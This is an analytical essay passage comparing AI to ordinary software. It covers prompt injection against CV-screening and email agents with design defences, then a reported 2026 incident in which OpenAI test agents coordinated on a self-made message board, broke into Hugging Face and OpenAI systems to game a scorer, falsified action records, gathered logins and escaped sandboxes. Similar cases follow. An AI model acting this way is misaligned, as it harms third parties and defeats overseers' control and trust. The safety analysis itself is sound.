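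The Therac-25 had also worked safely until somebody used it in a way that no test had covered, so ordinary software can hide a fault just as well. The difference is in how well developers can check a repair. Once engineers understood the Therac-25's timing fault, they could read the code, see exactly which edits the machine would miss, and check that the correction dealt with all of them. That did not protect patients from the separate fault at Yakima, but it did confirm that the first was fixed. After repairing a trained model, developers rely mostly on test results. They can show that the fault has become rare on the questions they asked, but they have no comparable way to show that it is gone.

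On this evidence, AI partly fits the likeness premise. Developers can notice faults, withdraw a bad version, find some causes and reduce the misbehaviour, often quickly. They are much less able to confirm that a repair is complete. That may be good enough for flattery or bad jokes, since users will report what remains, but it is a poor basis for trusting a model where one failure would be disastrous.

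### Commands and data

Engineers can confirm a repair most easily when they can rule out a whole class of faults by design. Programmers learned to do this with SQL injection, a weakness in websites that use databases. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to many databases.

Suppose a website looks up customers by surname. The program puts whatever a visitor types between two apostrophes in a command and sends the command to the database. This works for Smith. But when a customer types O'Brien, the database treats the apostrophe after the O as the end of the surname and tries to interpret "Brien" as part of the command. This usually produces an error message, but someone who chose the text carefully could make the database carry out their own commands, and copy or change everything in it.

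The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blank, so nothing in the surname can become a command. This protection follows from how the database works, so the programmer does not need to test millions of surnames.

Prompt injection looks similar at first. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment system in which the developer instructs a language model to judge whether each CV meets a job's requirements. An applicant includes a sentence in his CV that tells the model to approve him, and the model may obey it.

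David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can keep them apart. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token, with no separate channel for commands. He concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as they can prevent SQL injection.

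Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by marking where outside text begins and ends, training models to give priority to the developer's instructions, and filtering out suspicious passages. David C recommends some of these measures but warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection completely. He thinks filters that look for known phrases are especially weak because there are endless ways to reword an instruction.

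A defence that reduces a risk without removing it can still fail against repeated attempts. If it blocks 99% of attempts, and each has an independent chance of getting through, someone who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the company notices and stops them after 20 attempts, the chance is about 18%, which is a good reason to keep records and investigate failures, as David C advises. A parameterised query doesn't depend on this monitoring, because every attempt fails for the same reason, however many are made.

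Failure rates can be reassuring for a self-driving taxi because cyclists do not look for the rare situation in which it will fail to see them. But an attacker looks for inputs that make an AI system fail, so a 1% failure rate in ordinary use may not predict the rate under attack. Parnas had raised this objection to missile defence software, because the enemy could choose the conditions of the battle.

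### Ordinary code around the model

Classical security design still helps a great deal if engineers apply it to the system around the model. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", an older term for a program that can be tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has none. Since developers cannot rely on the model to recognize such tricks, he advises them to limit what it can do. The limits should be in ordinary code, which applies the same rule whatever the model outputs.

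For example, if an email assistant can read messages, send replies and delete files, anyone who sends it a message may be able to influence all three. A developer could write code that withdraws the assistant's permission to send or delete anything while it processes a stranger's message. The message might still lead to a misleading summary, but it could not make the assistant delete the user's files. David C quotes a simple version of this rule: when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to what that person would be allowed.

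He also cites work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on reducing prompt injection through design. Their system, CaMeL, takes the steps of a task from the user's request. Text that a model processes later can supply information for those steps but cannot add new ones. The central idea is to rebuild the old separation of commands from data outside the model, because the model itself has no such separation.

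This is the best evidence for a modest version of the likeness premise. Engineers can review and test such code by the usual methods, and they can know that the model cannot delete a file without permission even if they do not understand its weights. Drexler argued for controlling opaque systems this way, by restricting what crosses their boundaries.

A well-protected assistant can do less. People want an assistant that can read an invoice and pay it, so the outside text is supposed to affect what happens. A developer can allow payments only to known companies, set a maximum amount, or ask the user to confirm. Each of these rules narrows the task and depends on somebody having thought of the possible harm. David C accepts that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

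The history of SQL injection is also a worrying precedent. People first described the flaw in the 1990s, and David C reports that attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many unprotected websites. Although the flaw has a complete technical remedy, attacks became rare only after a decade of data leaks had led to better habits and safer default settings. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their products, this time without such a remedy.

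### AI as software in law

Officials have had to decide for practical reasons whether AI is software, and their answers have varied with the purpose. In 2023 CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, described AI as a type of software system and wanted AI developers to follow the security practices it already expected of other software makers. Prompt injection gives that position some support, because limiting permissions and keeping good records are established software practices that also help protect AI products, but it also shows why those practices may not be enough.

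The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would normally exclude a payroll system, but it clearly covers GPT-4o. This distinction is close to the one between ordinary software and trained models, though the Act also covers some systems that draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded by hand.

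The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, with or without AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless, including for medically recognised damage to mental health. Claimants normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which would be very difficult for someone who blames a chatbot's weights. A court can therefore presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely to be true. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption.

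## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person intended the break-in or told the agents to do it, whereas someone who plants instructions in a CV intends the result. OpenAI did not find out for about a week. Some people see the break-in as a familiar kind of security lapse, while others see it as the start of what they had been warning about for years.

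### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to obtain a "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves the attack worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the models without the full safeguards of its public products because it wanted to know what the models could do before it chose safeguards for releasing them. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

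The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems. They took no payment and read over a thousand transcripts, but they had only six days on site, and OpenAI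 could remove non-public information from their report.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. Agents also got into OpenAI's research systems, where they read 956 stored secrets.

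Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

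It had missed earlier signs. Agents had been leaving messages since May, during training, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators can read something like a motive in it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Most early accounts held that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but they no longer needed them. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They had also read a published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check *how*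 an agent had obtained its flag.

OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags immediately, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers did not intend. It also blames the agents' tendency to persist with impossible tasks, communicate without authorisation and readily adopt one another's goals. OpenAI's training may have encouraged these behaviours. In one training run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward. The GPT-4o update had gone wrong in a similar way, because OpenAI had rewarded something that only resembled what it wanted.

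Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or wrong, then joined it anyway. One stopped after writing "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and resumed. Some agents refused, including one that called what it saw on the board "clearly unethical" and then wrote "We won't."

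At most about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the message board. But of the 533 agents active on it while the attack was spreading, over 90% soon took part. Testing agents one at a time would have left out their influence on each other, so a tester might have concluded that the danger was small. Similarly, AT&T's switches had looked reliable until one failure set off the next.

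### Other companies and other tasks

By September, Anthropic had disclosed four similar cases in which its agents broke into other organisations' systems, and Meta had disclosed one, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* notes that in some cases the models got around their isolation, while in others they had been told that they were in a simulation when a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. That is about 8%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company told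 investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim, and it does not mean that there were 80 successful attacks.

Most of these cases involved tests of hacking, but one in Australia did not. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that during training in June, an OpenAI model had to find Victoria's public spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it could not find the figure, it gained access to a non-public part of a government statistics service, ran commands there, and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI says the model did not reach patient records, and the company apologised in September.

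### The case for an ordinary accident

Much of what happened in July looks like an ordinary accident. OpenAI was running a hacking test, and Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the company's statement that the model was instructed to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards, and the isolation was faulty. It had software that checks agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on this test. OpenAI later found that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

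Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames the company rather than the models for the break-in. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented it. She thinks OpenAI benefits from talk of machines with intentions, because such talk shifts responsibility away from the company and makes its products look powerful.

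OpenAI later built a test to estimate how much the missing safeguards mattered. It found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to break into the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is a large effect, but with enough agents, some would still misbehave. If one agent in 100 would misbehave without the safeguards and one in 10,000 with them, about three out of 30,000 would misbehave even with the safeguards. Even a few could matter, because in July a single request for help was enough to start a message board that drew in 1,200 agents.

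The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) is more hopeful, and its main precedent is a case from ordinary software, the Morris worm. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to measure the size of the network, but a bug made the program spread much faster than he expected. Within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet, and made many of them unusable. It reached far more machines than the agents at Hugging Face did.

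The people who stopped it were mostly strangers who happened to be able to reach one another. Officials and researchers met five days later and concluded that somebody should be in charge the next time. This led to the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, which started with four part-time workers. It took more than 15 years to build a wider network of such teams, with shared standards and enough trust to exchange information. The essay expresses hope that the break-in will lead to something similar for AI agents, but warns that there may not be 15 years to build it this time.

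The comparison with the Morris worm works well for how institutions responded, but less well for the program itself. Morris had written down everything his worm could do, so researchers at Berkeley and MIT could learn its methods by taking it apart overnight and reading it. OpenAI's staff had nothing comparable to read. In early July, after the agents had overloaded the shared internal system, the staff blocked a route the agents had used and rebuilt the system, which also wiped the message board. The evaluations resumed on 8 July, and that same day agents found another route and set up a new board.

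In earlier software failures, including CrowdStrike's, the fault didn't change while engineers worked on it. Here, staff repaired a weakness in the system, but the behaviour that had exploited it continued. New agents met the same impossible tasks and searched again, which was enough to defeat the repair. Nothing suggests that the agents meant to undo it.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The foundation's essay takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, Perrow argued that in some technologies, small failures combine in ways nobody foresees and spread before anyone can step in. Even flawless management, he argued, cannot prevent every serious accident in such a system. He called these accidents normal because they are built into the technology, not because they are harmless.

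According to the essay, Perrow meant to suggest that society might redesign or abandon such technologies. The essay then draws nearly the opposite lesson, that people may reasonably prefer an occasional accident to rebuilding a technology from scratch, and that an accident that does as little damage as the Morris worm is worth having because it prepares them for deliberate attacks. This argument holds only if accidents continue to do little damage. Perrow's theory gives no reason to expect that, since in his theory people cannot foresee how failures will combine.

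Perrow's account also fits poorly with Khlaaf's explanation, because a break-in that basic engineering would have prevented is not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. If this one was a normal accident, better engineering will not prevent all the others. Khlaaf's explanation seems better supported for the July break-in, given the missing monitoring and the ignored alarm. But OpenAI had tested its isolation, and the agents got through it partly by finding previously unknown weaknesses. As models get better at finding such weaknesses, current good engineering practice will protect against less of the danger.

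### The case for misalignment

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July essay, accepts most of the mitigating facts but argues that the break-in was still a case of misalignment. OpenAI gave the agents a goal, but nobody wrote or ordered the attack, and the agents came up with both the target and the method. The essay's reply to the objection that the agents were only doing what they were told is "that's how misalignment was always going to work". The essay assumed that the agents wanted the answer key. The investigators later corrected this, but the essay's argument doesn't depend on it.

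The Australian case makes this reading harder to dismiss. The model was looking up spending on skin medicines, so it cannot have taken the idea of breaking in from a hacking test. When the permitted ways of finding the answer failed, it tried others and broke into a government website.

The break-in is also relevant to Bostrom's argument about search. The agents involved could plan, unlike the evolved circuit that became a radio. OpenAI reports that some of them stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting logins and access that might help the group. This was a small instance of the resource gathering that Bostrom had warned about.

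The evidence on deception is mixed. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied wrote about altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that worked. In every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. The agents also left tens of thousands of readable messages and mostly explained themselves in plain words, which is nothing like the patient concealment in Bostrom's treacherous turn. But a falsified record also misleads human readers, whatever its purpose.

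People disagree about how close the agents came to escaping control. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) accepts that they had "gone rogue", but points out that they never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could stop the runs once it understood what was happening. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in The Nation. It is hard to know what that percentage measures. A full takeover would also involve surviving a shutdown and holding out against people trying to regain control, and the agents attempted neither. Cotra's prediction that later groups of agents will cover their tracks better is easier to assess. If she is right, there might not be another warning as clear as this one.

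The two readings are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Faulty isolation explains how the agents got out, but not why they went on to attack another company. Whoever failed to isolate the agents is responsible for what they did, and it still matters what kind of agents they were.

### Thompson and the bug-finding precedent

A few months before the break-in, Narayanan and Kapoor had used another precedent from software security to argue that governments could handle such dangers by ordinary means. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Thompson admires their view of AI as a normal technology and thinks it fits the economic evidence so far, because unemployment is low and employment is still growing in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. He is less sure that it fits the risks. Cars changed the world, he writes,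 but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". If AI systems learn to build better AI systems, their abilities could change much faster than those of any earlier technology.

Thompson concludes that AI is abnormal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he stresses that new abilities can surprise even the developers, and thinks this justifies extraordinary rules, including bans on selling products the government considers too dangerous. They complain that he does not say which rules.

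They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, falls on people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Control of nuclear weapons had all the drawbacks they fear, but it could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium. They see nothing comparable for AI, because rivals can match the best models within months. A government that tried to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore need ever stricter controls to gain very little time.

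They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it, and their best example is the history of bug-finding tools. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs and records the ones that make it crash. A symbolic execution engine treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would send the program down each path. Such tools have been "superhuman" for years, because no person could search for flaws on the same scale, and anyone can download them. Society adapted to them without emergency powers. Defenders used the same tools as attackers and had better access to the programs they were testing, so the tools made software safer overall.

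Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this was painful. They recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to put schools, hospitals and power grids in real danger unless somebody pays to protect them.

One episode from the break-in supports the case against restricting downloadable AI models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which went through a record of more than 17,000 events. A rule that kept such models out of circulation would have kept this one from the defenders too.

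### From finding a flaw to using it

The precedent concerns tools that report flaws, such as fuzzers, which give the user a list of crashes. Someone then has to work out which crashes are dangerous and decide whether to repair the flaw, report it or exploit it. An agent can do all of this without waiting for anyone. Early on 11 July, one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face, and another confirmed it and posted the result. Hundreds of agents then began to use it, and by the afternoon one of them could run its own commands on the company's servers.

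That speed weakens the defenders' main advantage, which is that they can study their own code more closely than an outsider can. After finding a flaw, they still have to write a repair, test it and install it without breaking anything else. Attackers used to be slowed down too, because turning a crash into a working attack took skill. An agent that can do this quickly reduces the attacker's delay much more than the defender's.

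The law can also deter a person who uses a fuzzer. The reply to Thompson mostly concerns misuse, where a criminal chooses a victim and uses AI to help with the attack. At Hugging Face no person chose the victim, so threatening criminals with prosecution would have made no difference.

Programs that act on flaws are not new, as a defender of the precedent could point out. Security testers have long used free software that contains ready-made attacks, and the Morris worm broke into thousands of machines. But people had put those attacks into the programs in advance, and testers also picked the target. The agents found new weaknesses as they went and settled on a target that their developers had never considered.

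The precedent does hold for an agent that can only report what it finds. A company could give such an agent a copy of the company's code, with no connection to anything else, and treat the results as it would a fuzzer's. The agent would then be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. ExploitGym can't work that way because it measures whether a model can carry out an attack. Many customers will also want agents that repair the flaws they find, which requires being able to act.

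Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology). They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and say that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in. But they also say that companies need to do more than apply 30-year-old security practices to agents. In their view, people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in new methods, turn those methods into usable tools, and change how AI companies are run so that staff use them.

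They also want the law to make it clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. This shifts their emphasis but not their principles, since their earlier essay recommended resilience partly because it imposed no costs on those companies. Liability is not extraordinary by their own definition, because it falls on the responsible party, it normally follows a harm, and legislators and courts can establish it in the usual way.

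They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up. This is less reassuring than the bug-finding precedent seemed, because it depends on companies doing something that OpenAI had not done in July. Later events are only partly encouraging. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped its sandbox during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, compared with about a week in July. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.
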